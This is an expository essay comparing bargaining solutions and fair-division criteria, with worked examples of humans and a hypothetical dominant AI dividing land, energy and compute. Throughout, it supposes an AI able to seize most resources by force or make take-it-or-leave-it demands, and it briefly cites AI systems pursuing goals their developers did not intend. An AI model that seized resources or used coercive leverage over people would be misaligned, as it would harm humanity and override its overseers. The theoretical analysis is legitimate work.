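# Fair division or threat-point bargaining: how humans and a dominant AI might divide resources

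## How can a division between humans and a dominant AI be modelled?

Bargaining theory and fair-division theory are branches of economics that study how several parties can divide something they hold or produce together. Bargaining theorists start with what each party would get if talks failed, then work out how the parties will share whatever an agreement adds to that. Fair-division theorists assess the shares themselves, for example by asking whether anyone would prefer someone else's share, and don't take threats into account. Both approaches tend to give equal shares when two equally strong parties want the same goods, but they give different results when one party could take most of the goods without an agreement.

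A dominant AI would be in that position. The term means an AI system, or a group of them acting as one party, that could take most or all resources even if humans resisted. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that writers who have applied bargaining theory to humans and AI have mostly asked whether the two would fight. These writers have paid less attention to how the two would divide resources in peace.

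### An example with 100 units

Suppose that humans and a dominant AI would have 100 units of resources between them if they cooperated, where a unit might be a bundle of land, energy and computing power. If they fail to agree, the AI seizes what it can. Humans resist, stop maintaining power stations and chip factories, and destroy some of what they hold, so 20 units are lost. The AI ends up with 70 and humans with 10. These figures are arbitrary. The important assumptions are that the AI can seize most, but not all, of the resources and that it loses something by doing so.

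Bargaining theorists measure outcomes in *utility*, a number that represents how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded the field, builds this scale from choices between gambles. To use Nash's example of new cars, if a man finds a guaranteed Buick as good as some gamble between a Cadillac and no car, the odds in that gamble fix the Buick's place on his scale. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so comparing a 10 on one party's scale with a 10 on the other's requires a further assumption.

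The example simplifies by assuming that each unit of resources gives either party one unit of utility and that the AI gives no weight to human interests. In Mohseni's model, each further unit adds less to the human payoff than the last, which is plausible because the first units feed people. The AI's progress towards its own goal grows in proportion to the resources it holds, as long as humans get enough to keep supplying what it needs. A separate parameter sets how much the AI cares about the human payoff.

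The *feasible set* contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement could produce. Here it consists of all pairs of shares that add up to 100 or less. An agreement can also be a lottery. In an example from Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema agree to toss a coin.

The *disagreement point*, often called the threat point, is the pair of payoffs that follows if there is no agreement, here 10 for humans and 70 for the AI. The *surplus* is what agreement adds to the total of these payoffs, here 20 units. Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas either party can bring about disagreement alone by refusing.

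In ordinary negotiations, disagreement often leaves things as they were. Kıbrıs's main example is a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge during its accession. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. If humans and a dominant AI fail to agree, humans may not be able to return to their earlier position. Suppose that humans would have had 40 units in a world without the AI. This *no-interaction baseline* is four times what they get at the disagreement point.

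An agreement is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if no other feasible agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Every division that uses up all 100 units is efficient, including one that gives the AI everything. Fighting is inefficient, because it destroys 20 units that the two could have shared.

*Individual rationality* is the condition that nobody gets less from the agreement than at the disagreement point. It holds because either side can refuse an agreement. The AI will not accept less than 70 when it can seize 70, and humans will not accept less than 10.

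| Outcome | Humans | AI | Efficient? | Individually rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 70 | No | Yes, by definition |
| A wasteful deal | 15 | 75 | No | Yes |
| A lopsided deal | 20 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | Yes | No, the AI gets less than 70 |
| Near-total transfer | 5 | 95 | Yes | No, humans get less than 10 |

Only divisions that leave humans between 10 and 30 units meet both conditions. This rules out equal shares and any division that restores the 40 units humans would have had without the AI. Mohseni makes the general point that a bargain can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker side worse off than if it had never met the stronger.

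The model treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same feasible set and the same disagreement point, however different they are in other ways. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to this. In the example, the model leaves out who built the power stations and whether the AI would get its 70 units by theft or by outbidding people in a lawful market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (2004) includes the same complaint among the reasons for doubting that bargaining theory has much to do with distributive justice. Fair-division theorists use more information, since they need to know who holds which goods as well as how satisfied each party is.

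### Prediction and recommendation

Asking how humans and an AI "should" divide 100 units can mean asking what terms will result, given what each side wants and can do, or what terms ought to result. Economists call theories that address the first question positive and those that address the second normative. People easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. The AI may be likely to end up with 80 units without being entitled to them, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might not offer equal shares even if they are fair. Inferring either answer from the other requires an additional premise, which is usually what people dispute.

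Nash's wording is one reason his solution can be read as either a prediction or a standard of fairness. He describes it as the amount of satisfaction each individual "should expect to get", which sounds like a forecast that rational bargainers would make about themselves. Three pages later, he says the same point represents the agreements that the two might accept "as fair bargains". According to Kıbrıs, Nash meant his rule as a description, which economists should judge by how well it fits real negotiations. A bargaining rule can also be treated as an arbitrator's advice and judged by whether it helps the parties reach a desirable agreement.

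Philosophers took up the second reading within a few years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Braithwaite claimed in a lecture that many questions of distributive justice have the same structure as Nash's problem.

Accepting Nash's theory requires different beliefs depending on whether it is read as a prediction about negotiators or as a guide for an arbitrator. Efficiency is easy to defend on either reading, because rational negotiators will not stop at a deal that both could improve on, and a sensible arbitrator would not propose one. Symmetry, the assumption that parties in identical positions get identical payoffs, is harder to defend as a prediction. Nash explains it as equality of bargaining skill, which is hard to believe of humans and a dominant AI. Mohseni drops the assumption and gives the AI a separate weight for advantages such as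 patience, speed of action and the ability to commit itself. An arbitrator can accept symmetry without any belief about skill, simply because neither party deserves favour merely for being the party it is.

Whether Nash's solution is a sensible standard of fairness is still debated. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1992 that people misunderstand Nash's motives when they read his axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. Mariotti agrees about the axioms but defends the solution on other grounds. He uses a weak test of fairness, which an outcome fails if another feasible outcome would give both parties higher payoffs, either directly or if their payoffs were swapped. Mariotti proves that Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, is the only one that always passes this test and gives the same answer whatever scales measure the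 two utilities.

The proof is mathematically sound, but Mariotti's arbitrator applies the test only to what each party gets beyond the disagreement point. In the example, the arbitrator would compare a gain of 10 for humans with a gain of 10 for the AI and find the division acceptable, without considering whether the AI should have the 70 units it could seize. The argument therefore supports a fair division of the surplus, but it doesn't establish that the surplus is the right thing to divide, which is the source of most of the disagreement between bargaining theory and fair division.

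### Humans and the AI as two parties

Bargaining theorists have treated large, divided groups as single bargainers since the theory began. Nash wrote about two individuals, but the cases he had in mind included trade between two nations and negotiations between an employer and a labour union. Treating humanity and a population of AI systems this way still needs some justification, and Mohseni gives the fullest one, as a set of three assumptions.

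Modelling the division as bargaining assumes that humans and the AI can have distinct preferences, even if they turn out to agree. If the AI's goals matched human interests perfectly, there would be no conflict to resolve by bargaining. The assumption does not require the AI to have feelings or conscious desires. Mohseni treats what the members of a population reliably do as evidence of its preferences, and cites experiments in which AI systems act as if they pursue goals, sometimes ones their developers did not intend.

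Each party must also be able to affect what the other gets. Humans supply labour and chips, and they can leave an AI worse off if it tries to do without their consent. The AI affects humans through what it produces and the resources it uses up. This goes beyond Nash's original case, in which neither individual could affect the other's well-being without consent. In his example, Bill and Jack barter a book and a bat for a pen and a knife, and each keeps what he brought if they don't agree. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role, which include bargaining between humans and a dominant AI.

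The remaining assumption is that the division depends on what would happen if the parties stopped cooperating. An AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials lowers what humans would keep in that case, even if there is no war.

Mohseni argues that a bargaining model can apply without explicit negotiation, because it is enough that what one party does affects the other. This matters because humans and a dominant AI may never negotiate. Humanity has no single spokesman, and AI systems may spread through the economy without anyone agreeing terms. Workers who withhold labour and an AI that shifts to suppliers who need no humans still change each other's prospects, even if they never communicate.

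The reply supports the general claim that power to withhold or to harm influences who gets what, but it gives less support to any precise formula. Nash assumed that the two parties could discuss the situation, agree on a joint plan and rely on its enforcement, meaning that some third party or mechanism makes breaking an agreement worse for a party than keeping it. Parties who influence each other without talk or enforcement might settle on a different division, or on none. Mohseni concedes part of this, accepting that Nash's axioms do not strictly justify the choice to use Nash's product in the model, though some of the results hold without it.

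The model also stops working if the AI is so dominant that it has nothing to gain from an agreement. Nash considered only cases in which both parties could gain, and in this example they can gain only because a conflict would destroy 20 units. If the AI could instead seize all 100 units and lose nothing, the disagreement point would be 0 for humans and 100 for the AI, leaving no surplus to share. An AI that cared only about its own share would then have no reason to agree to anything.

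Treating several AI systems as a single agent is reasonable if they would act together when cooperation with humans broke down, as copies of one model with the same goals might. If they would not, treating them as one leaves out competition between them, which can raise or lower the human share. Rival AIs that want human partners may offer humans a larger share, though Mohseni finds a limit to how large. But a variant that leaves resources to humans keeps fewer for itself. If variants that keep more also spread faster, humans may later face a different population of AIs from the one they reached an agreement with.

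A model that treats humans as a single party leaves out how the gain is divided among them. An AI depends on some people more than on others. Mohseni shows that if it can buy the same input from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A group that alone controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, can hold out for more. So a deal that gives "humans" 20 units might give most of the gain to a few chip owners.

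With more than two parties, subgroups can also make separate agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this possibility moves the analysis from simple bargaining to the wider theory of cooperative games. For example, an AI and the chip owners might reach an agreement that excludes everyone else, which a two-party model cannot represent.

Many people would object to the idea of bargaining with an AI at all, because they see AI as a tool. Mohseni accepts that this may be right and replies that the second party is then whoever controls the AI. Someone still has to receive the 100 units, the controllers could still seize most of them, and the model replaces the AI's care for humans with the controllers' care for everyone else. The objection changes who the second party is, which matters for politics and law, but the problem keeps the same structure.

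The example raises two questions. The first is whether the right model for terms between humans and a dominant AI lets the AI's power to seize 70 units affect what humans get. The second arises if fairness requires giving humans more than 30 units, which is the most the AI would concede out of self-interest. Does that requirement have any force when nobody can enforce it?

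## Why do bargaining solutions favour a party that could seize everything?

In the example with 100 units, the three best-known bargaining solutions all give humans 20 units and the AI 80. The solutions rest on different reasoning, but each starts from what the parties would get without an agreement, 10 for humans and 70 for the AI, and divides only the surplus of 20. The more an AI could seize, the larger its starting share and, usually, the smaller the surplus.

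### Nash's axioms and formula

Nash derived his solution from axioms, conditions he thought any solution should meet. Kıbrıs's modern statement has four, including efficiency, symmetry and *scale invariance*. Scale invariance means that changing the arbitrary zero or unit of a party's utility scale doesn't change who gets which goods.

Under the remaining axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, if some agreements turn out to be impossible but the one the parties would have chosen is still available, they should still choose it. Nash argues that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other bargains. That promise narrows their options but gives them no reason to change their minds about which is best.

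Only one solution satisfies all four axioms. Let *h* and *a* be the payoffs that humans and the AI get from an agreement, and let *h₀* and *a₀* be their payoffs at the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the individually rational agreement with the largest value of

(h − h₀) × (a − a₀).

In Nash's barter example, the best exchange between Bill and Jack raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also handed over his box, his gain would fall to 8 and Jack's would rise to 6, for a product of 48. The two gains are measured on different scales, so Bill's larger number doesn't mean that he does better out of the deal. When both parties value money in proportion to its amount and can pay each other, Nash's formula gives them equal monetary profits.

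To prove the result, Nash rescales both utilities so that each party gets 0 at the disagreement point and 1 from the agreement with the largest product of gains. No feasible agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could mix a small chance of it with the (1, 1) agreement and get a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which payoffs add up to 2 or less. In that larger set, (1, 1) is the only point that is both efficient and symmetric, so it is the solution. Shrinking the larger set to the original one removes only agreements that the parties hadn't chosen, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

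After subtracting the disagreement payoffs, humans and the AI have a surplus of 20 units to divide, which both value in the same way. Efficiency and symmetry alone imply that each gets 10 units of it.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

Most criticism of Nash's theory concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives. Mariotti thinks it may be a sensible rule for one person's choices but finds it hard to see as a requirement of fair arbitration. Suppose the AI couldn't use more than 80 units. The most it could gain from an agreement falls from 20 units to 10, while humans could still gain as much as 20. The Nash solution stays at 20 units for humans and 80 for the AI, because it didn't give the AI more than 80 before. An arbitrator might think the AI should now get less, because it has less to gain from an agreement.

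In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) found a different set of four axioms that also leads to a unique solution. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced Nash's remaining axiom with *monotonicity*, the requirement that a party should not end up with less when new agreements become possible and the other party's best possible payoff stays the same.

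The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose each party could gain at most 10 over its disagreement payoff, and the best compromise gives each a gain of 7.5. A new technology then allows an agreement with gains of 7 for humans and 10 for the AI. For any given gain to the AI, humans can now gain at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to the new agreement, because the product of the two gains is 70 instead of 56.25, and the human gain drops from 7.5 to 7. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which can mix the new agreement with others by lottery, both gains rise to 7.69.

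The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which

(h − h₀) ÷ (H − h₀) = (a − a₀) ÷ (A − a₀).

Here *H* and *A* are the highest payoffs each party could get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. Each party therefore gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. If the AI can use only 80 units, that fraction is two-thirds, which gives humans 23.3 units and the AI 76.7.

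Kalai proposed the egalitarian solution in 1977. It is simpler still, since it gives both parties the largest equal gain that they can have:

h − h₀ = a − a₀.

As Kıbrıs shows, the egalitarian solution satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, under which no party ever loses when more agreements become possible. However, it is not scale invariant. A party can still choose any zero for its utility scale, but the size of the scale's unit affects the outcome, so someone has to decide how much human utility equals how much AI utility. Because the solution equalizes gains in utility, the party that benefits more from each unit of resources gets fewer units. If each unit of resources added 4 to human utility and 1 to the AI's, humans would get 4 of the 20 surplus units and the AI would get 16.

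Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, defends such comparisons of utility by arguing that arbitrators make them all the time, for example when they argue that one group's loss is less serious than another's. An arbitrator comparing two groups of people can draw on what people have in common, but it is much less clear what the arbitrator could draw on to compare a human's utility with an AI's.

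### Why each solution starts from the disagreement point

All three formulas subtract *h₀* and *a₀*. One reason is individual rationality, since either party can veto an agreement that leaves it worse off.

The other reason is that a utility scale has no natural zero. Nash needed a point from which to measure both parties' gains, and he chose the outcome in which they don't cooperate. This choice has a large effect on the division. Adding 90 to every number on a party's scale doesn't change what that party prefers. A solution that doesn't depend on the zero, and that considers only individually rational agreements, must therefore ignore the 90 units an AI would have without a deal, and treat an AI that can get between 90 and 100 units exactly like a party that can get between 0 and 10.

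A bargaining solution can ignore the disagreement point. The *utilitarian* rule selects the agreement with the largest total utility, so it can violate individual rationality, as Kıbrıs points out. If every unit of resources is worth the same to both parties, all divisions tie, because each has a total utility of 100. If human utility is the square root of human resources and the AI's utility equals its resources, the rule gives humans a quarter of one unit. If human utility is instead 20 times that square root, the rule gives humans all 100 units, which the AI would refuse. Leaving threats out therefore doesn't by itself help the weaker party, because the result can depend entirely on how someone chose to compare utilities.

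### What humans get if the AI could seize everything

Now suppose that the AI could take everything that survives a conflict, and that a conflict would destroy only 10 units. The disagreement point is then 0 for humans and 90 for the AI. If humans get *h* units under an agreement, the AI gains 10 − *h*, so the Nash product is *h* × (10 − *h*). This product is 24 when humans get 4 or 6 units and reaches its maximum of 25 when they get 5. The Nash solution therefore gives humans 5 units and the AI 95.

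The other two solutions give the same division. Each party could gain at most 10 units, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each a gain of 5 units. The egalitarian solution requires equal gains, so it also gives each party 5.

If the AI would end up with everything that survived a conflict, humans get half of what the conflict would destroy. They get 10 units if it would destroy 20, and half a unit if it would destroy 1. Their share depends on how much of the 100 units they produced only to the extent that they could stop producing it or destroy it. An AI that learned to run the power stations itself might reduce what a conflict would destroy from 10 units to 4. The human share would then fall from 5 to 2, even if the AI never used force.

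As seizure becomes costless, the human share approaches zero, and at the limit there is no surplus left to bargain over.

If a conflict would instead destroy everything, both parties would have a disagreement payoff of zero, and all three solutions would give them 50 units each. The resources, the preferences and the rule for dividing the surplus are the same as before, so humans get 50 units rather than 5 only because the threat point has changed.

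### Diminishing returns and unequal bargaining weights

So far, each unit of resources has been worth as much to humans as the one before. With diminishing returns, as in Mohseni's model, human utility rises more slowly as resources grow, so its graph is curved. In a standard example, utility is the square root of resources, so four times the resources makes humans only twice as well off.

Suppose that human utility is the square root of human resources, h, while the AI's utility still equals its resources and the disagreement point is again 0 and 90. The Nash product is now √h × (10 − h), which is largest when humans get 3.33 units. The human share falls because, at 5 units each, a small transfer from humans to the AI raises the AI's utility gain by 20% per unit and lowers the human gain by only 10% per unit. Shifting resources to the AI therefore increases the product until the two rates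 meet at 15%, when humans have 3.33 units.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives humans 3.82 units, at which each party gets about 62% of its largest possible utility gain. The parties in Kıbrıs's tariff example get the same fractions. When the candidate country's payoff changes from linear to a square root, the tariff it can charge falls from one half to one third under the Nash rule and to 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

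Curvature also describes a party's attitude to risk. Humans with square-root utility would be equally happy with 2.5 units for certain or a coin toss between 10 units and nothing. The AI, whose utility is linear, would need 5 units for certain to give up the same coin toss. Under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, a party gets more when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Kıbrıs credits the proof to Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler in 1981.

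*Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, questions why a fair solution would reward a party for tolerating risk. The objection is stronger when the curvature of humans' utility reflects need, since humans then get less because the first few units matter so much to them. The result is easier to accept as a prediction, because people who would be badly hurt by getting nothing will settle for less.

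A party can gain by hiding this weakness. Kıbrıs reports that under the Nash rule each party does best to claim the least curved utility consistent with its known preferences, whatever the other party claims. If both do this when dividing a single good, they get equal shares. Humans who convinced the AI that their utility was linear would get 5 units instead of 3.33. But Nash assumed that each party knows the other's preferences, and an AI with access to human economic records would probably know that people need food and so don't have linear utility.

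The table gives the human share in each case, in units of resources.

| Disagreement point (humans, AI) | Human utility | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 70 | Linear | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0, 90 | Linear | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 99 | Linear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | Linear | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0, 90 | Square root | 3.33 | 3.82 | 7.30 |
| 0, 0 | Square root | 33.3 | 38.2 | 90.5 |

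The generous-looking egalitarian figures in the last two rows assume that one point of human utility counts the same as one point of AI utility. Doubling all the numbers on the human scale would reduce the 7.30 units to 5.37, even though human preferences would be unchanged. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky figures would stay the same.

In these cases, curvature has a smaller effect than the threat point. Under the Nash solution, the human share falls by a third when human utility changes from linear to square-root, and by nine-tenths when the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, 90). Much stronger curvature could reduce the human share further. If human utility were the tenth root of resources, the Nash solution would give humans 0.91 of the 10 surplus units.

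Without the symmetry axiom, the remaining three axioms allow a whole family of solutions, known as *asymmetric* or weighted Nash solutions. Each party has a weight that stands for its bargaining power, and the two weights add up to 1. With a weight of *w* on the AI, the solution maximises

(h − h₀)¹⁻ʷ × (a − a₀)ʷ.

When utility is linear, each party gets a fraction of the surplus equal to its bargaining weight. Suppose the AI has a weight of 0.9 and, without a deal, would get 90 units while humans would get 0. Under the bargaining solution, humans get 1 unit and the AI gets 99. If human utility is instead the square root of the units humans receive, and the weights stay the same, humans get 0.53 units.

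These weights need a justification other than the AI's ability to seize resources, because the disagreement point already reflects that ability. Giving the AI a weight of 0.9 merely because it would win a conflict counts the same advantage twice. Greater patience could justify a higher weight, since a party that can wait has less reason to concede.

### What happens when a party's fallback improves

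Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, studied what happens when one party's disagreement payoff rises while the possible agreements and everyone else's disagreement payoffs stay the same. He found that the best-known solutions give that party a higher payoff. Bossert says the condition Thomson tested requires that the party at least not lose, and reports that the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all satisfy it.

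With linear utility, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. As long as there is some surplus, humans get

50 + (h₀ − a₀) ÷ 2.

Every additional unit that the AI could secure without an agreement therefore reduces the human share by half a unit, if the humans' own fallback stays the same. If the AI could take that unit from what humans would otherwise keep, the human share falls by a full unit, because *h₀* falls as *a₀* rises. This gives both parties a reason to strengthen their fallback positions before they negotiate, and Nash later analysed how they would choose their threats.

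Under the formula, a threat to do equal damage to both sides also leaves the division unchanged. If humans could make a conflict leave each side 5 units worse off, the disagreement point in the original example would move from (10, 70) to (5, 65). The surplus would grow from 20 units to 30, but humans would still end up with 20. To improve their terms, humans need a threat that would harm the AI more than it harms them.

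The same property means that small agreements along the way need not affect the final one. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 90) and the parties guarantee each other one extra unit whether or not they reach a full agreement. The disagreement point moves to (1, 91), but the solution is still (5, 95). One of the axioms in *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) is a version of this condition, in which moving the disagreement point towards the solution leaves the solution unchanged. Together with other requirements, it leads to a family of solutions that keep the parties' gains in fixed proportions.

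Thomson also considered a stronger condition, that nobody except the party with the improved fallback should gain. With two parties and the usual background assumptions, this is equivalent to the weaker condition. With three or more, Bossert reports that the egalitarian solution satisfies it but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do not. Under those two solutions, if an AI bargained with a group of chip owners and the rest of humanity, a rise in what the AI could seize might also benefit the chip owners, at the expense of everyone else. This can't happen if the parties are simply dividing a fixed total that all of them value linearly, because the others then lose equal amounts. It requires a more complicated set of possible agreements.

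Bossert uses a related condition to single out the egalitarian solution when there are at least three parties. Suppose power shifts from the chip owners to the AI, so the AI's disagreement payoff rises and theirs falls. Bossert requires that the AI not lose, that the chip owners not gain, and that nobody else gain more than the AI or lose more than the chip owners. Only the egalitarian solution satisfies this requirement along with individual rationality, a weak form of efficiency and a continuity condition. Bossert calls the requirement a fairness condition. It protects bystanders, but the party that loses power still ends up worse off.

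### The case for letting threats count

The main defence of these solutions is that a party offered less than it could take has no reason to agree. If the AI could get 90 units by force, an equal division would require it to give up 40 in return for nothing it values. If humans insist on 50 units and the AI cares only about its own share, the likely result is conflict, in which the humans get nothing, so an agreement that gives them 5 units is better for them.

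This defence doesn't depend on the details of Nash's theory. Any solution that respects the AI's veto must leave it at least 90 units, so humans can get at most 10. Replacing one axiom with another therefore won't produce a result like 50, and someone who finds 5 units outrageous wouldn't be much happier with 10. The AI's advantage comes mostly from the disagreement point, and the solutions then treat both parties alike.

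Treating the parties alike in this sense can give surprising results even when nobody is threatening anyone. INET takes an example from a textbook by Hargreaves and Varoufakis, in which two friends are on holiday on a Greek island. One finds $100, but only the other has the passport needed to change it into euros. Neither can spend the money without the other, so if they have the same utility function, the Nash solution gives them $50 each. They might both feel that the finder deserves more. The formula reflects only each friend's ability to block the deal, so it doesn't settle whether the division is just.

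The defence also justifies only part of the division. The AI's veto explains why it gets at least 90 units, but not how the surplus is split. The AI would also accept 99.9 units, and humans would still be better off with 0.1 than with nothing. Only the symmetry axiom gives humans half of the surplus. Kıbrıs describes a *dictatorial* rule that gives one party as much as possible while everyone else gets their disagreement payoffs. With the AI as dictator, humans would get nothing, yet the rule satisfies scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and even strong monotonicity, and in this example it is also efficient.

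To support his solution with more than axioms, Nash analysed a game in which both parties simultaneously name the payoff they want. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. If not, they usually get their disagreement payoffs, but have a small chance of receiving their demands anyway. Nash showed that as this chance shrinks to zero, the game's equilibrium approaches his solution, which gives humans 5 units in the example.

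The result assumes that neither party can move first. If an AI could commit to a final demand of 99.9 units before humans spoke, they would have to choose between 0.1 units and nothing.

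## What do fair-division criteria require, and why do threats not count?

Fair-division theorists usually start with goods that all the claimants own together. No claimant holds a share before the division, so nobody has a fallback position that could serve as a disagreement point. Theorists judge a division by comparing the shares with one another or with an equal split.

### Proportionality, envy-freeness and the market from equal incomes

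In one of the oldest fair procedures, one person cuts and the other chooses. *Fair and Square* (2017), a paper on dividing land, finds an allusion to it in Genesis 13. The modern theory began during the Second World War with three Polish mathematicians, Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach. The article *Knaster* on MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, illustrates their problem with the example of an inheritance. Three children can split money into thirds but not the family home, so they need another arrangement that each considers fair.

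Steinhaus proposed *proportionality*, which requires that each of *n* claimants get a share they consider worth at least 1/*n* of the whole. Because claimants use their own valuations, two people with different tastes can both believe they got more than half. Banach and Knaster suggested a procedure that works for any number of people. One person cuts a piece they consider worth exactly 1/*n*. The others inspect it in turn, and anyone who thinks it is worth more than 1/*n* trims it to 1/*n*. The last person to cut or trim the piece takes it, and the rest start again with what remains.

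A claimant can receive a proportional share and still prefer someone else's. Suppose one of three claimants values her own share at 34% of the whole, a neighbour's at 50% and the remaining share at 16%. She has more than a third, but she would rather have the neighbour's share. *Envy-freeness* rules this out by requiring that no claimant prefer another's share to its own. Thomson (2007) says in *Fair Allocation Rules* that economists usually credit the idea to Duncan Foley, who published it in 1967, although Jan Tinbergen had described the same test in 1953. The name is misleading because the test involves no emotion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can "envy" someone in this sense without knowing that they exist.

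If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, every envy-free division is also proportional, because a share worth at least as much as each of the others can't be below average. With two claimants, the conditions are equivalent.

Giving everyone the same fraction of every good meets both conditions, but it is usually inefficient, because people with different tastes could gain by swapping. Economists therefore often use equal division as a minimum, requiring only that nobody prefer it to their own share. They can also use it as a starting point for trade. In the *market from equal incomes*, each claimant gets the same budget and buys what it likes best at prices that make demand equal supply. Nobody envies anyone else, because everyone could have afforded everyone else's bundle. The resulting division is also efficient, as it is in any perfectly competitive market.

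*Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian 1974) studies divisions that are both envy-free and efficient. According to Thomson, the equal-income market shows that such divisions exist under standard assumptions, including that people like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes, and Varian found that they may not exist without that assumption. The *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian says that Ronald Dworkin's ideal of equality of resources relies heavily on this idea.

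These tests use only each claimant's own preferences. An arbitrator can check whether humans would prefer the AI's share without comparing human satisfaction with AI satisfaction, a comparison the egalitarian bargaining solution requires. Thomson also describes a weaker test, *no-domination*, which requires only that nobody get at least as much of every good as someone else and more of at least one. An arbitrator could apply it without knowing what the AI wants.

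### An example with land and orbital energy

Suppose humans and the AI have to divide the Earth's land and the energy that orbiting solar collectors could supply. Humans value all the land at 70 and all the energy at 30. The AI values them at 20 and 80. Both goods are divisible, and half of a good is worth half as much as all of it.

Splitting each good in half gives both parties a payoff of 50. Both do better if humans take all the land and the AI takes all the energy, for payoffs of 70 and 80. Both payoffs are above 50, so the division is proportional. It is also envy-free, since humans value the AI's energy at 30 and the AI values the humans' land at 20.

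The equal-income market leads to the same division. If each party has 50 tokens and each good costs 50, humans get 1.4 points of value per token from land and 0.6 from energy, so they spend everything on land. The AI gets 0.4 from land and 1.6 from energy, so it spends everything on energy.

This division also has the largest possible product of payoffs, 70 × 80 = 5,600. Giving humans a tenth of the energy would reduce the product to 5,256, and giving the AI a tenth of the land would reduce it to 5,166. When claimants value goods additively, the equal-income market maximises this product. Its division is therefore the Nash bargaining solution when both parties would get nothing without an agreement.

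Cutting and choosing is also envy-free, but it favours the chooser. If humans cut without knowing the AI's tastes, they might put five-sevenths of the land, worth 50 to them, in one pile and everything else in the other. The AI would take the second pile, which it values at 85.7. If the AI cut instead, it could make two piles that it valued equally by putting five-eighths of the energy in one and everything else in the other. Humans would take the second pile, which they value at 81.25.

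Pazner and Schmeidler proposed another criterion, *egalitarian-equivalence*, in 1978. A division meets it if there is a single bundle that every claimant finds exactly as good as its own share. If that bundle must contain the same fraction of each good, the efficient solution gives humans all the land and one-eleventh of the energy. Each party is then as well off as if it had 72.7% of everything. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same result when both parties would get nothing without an agreement.

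In this example, fair-division theorists and bargaining theorists can arrive at the same shares if neither party has a fallback, but they disagree if one does.

### What happens if the AI could seize 90

Suppose the AI could seize all the energy and land, but doing so would ruin half the land. The AI would get a payoff of 90, and humans would get nothing.

The AI would then refuse any agreement that gave humans more than half the land, so the efficient agreements that both sides would accept give humans between none and half of it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both choose the midpoint, where humans get a quarter of the land, which they value at 17.5, and the AI gets everything else, which it values at 95. Humans fall 32.5 short of a proportional share, and they envy the AI, whose share they value at 82.5. The division violates even no-domination, because the AI has more of both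 goods.

| Division | Human payoff | AI payoff | Envy-free? | Would the AI accept it if it could seize 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each party | 50 | 50 | Yes | No |
| Land to humans, energy to the AI | 70 | 80 | Yes | No |
| All the land and 1/11 of the energy to humans | 72.7 | 72.7 | Yes | No |
| Humans cut and the AI chooses | 50 | 85.7 | Yes | No |
| A quarter of the land to humans, the rest to the AI | 17.5 | 95 | No | Yes |

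Humans still do better than with a single good, where the same threat left them with 5. A quarter of the land is worth only 5 to the AI but 17.5 to humans, so the AI can make a concession while giving up little.

Different tastes also leave more room for a division that is both fair and acceptable to the AI. Humans need five-sevenths of the land to reach 50, which leaves the AI with 85.7. Some division is therefore both proportional and individually rational as long as the AI could seize no more than 85.7. If it could seize no more than 80, it would also accept the equal-income market division.

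When both parties value a single good in the same way, a proportional division gives each of them half. If the AI could seize more than half, that division would give it less than it could take, and an arbitrator would have to give up either proportionality or the AI's consent.

### Why fair-division theorists leave threats out

The AI's power to seize goods changes what it would accept, but not which divisions are proportional or envy-free. In Thomson's basic model, a fair-division problem consists only of the claimants' preferences and the total resources, which they own collectively, so who would win a fight is not part of the problem. Theorists exclude threats by assumption, so their results don't give the AI any reason to accept less than it could take.

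The assumption makes sense when the claimants have equal title. If three siblings inherit a house, the strongest could lock the others out, but that doesn't entitle him to a larger share. He would be threatening to take something that partly belongs to them, and counting that threat in his favour would reward him for being able to violate their title.

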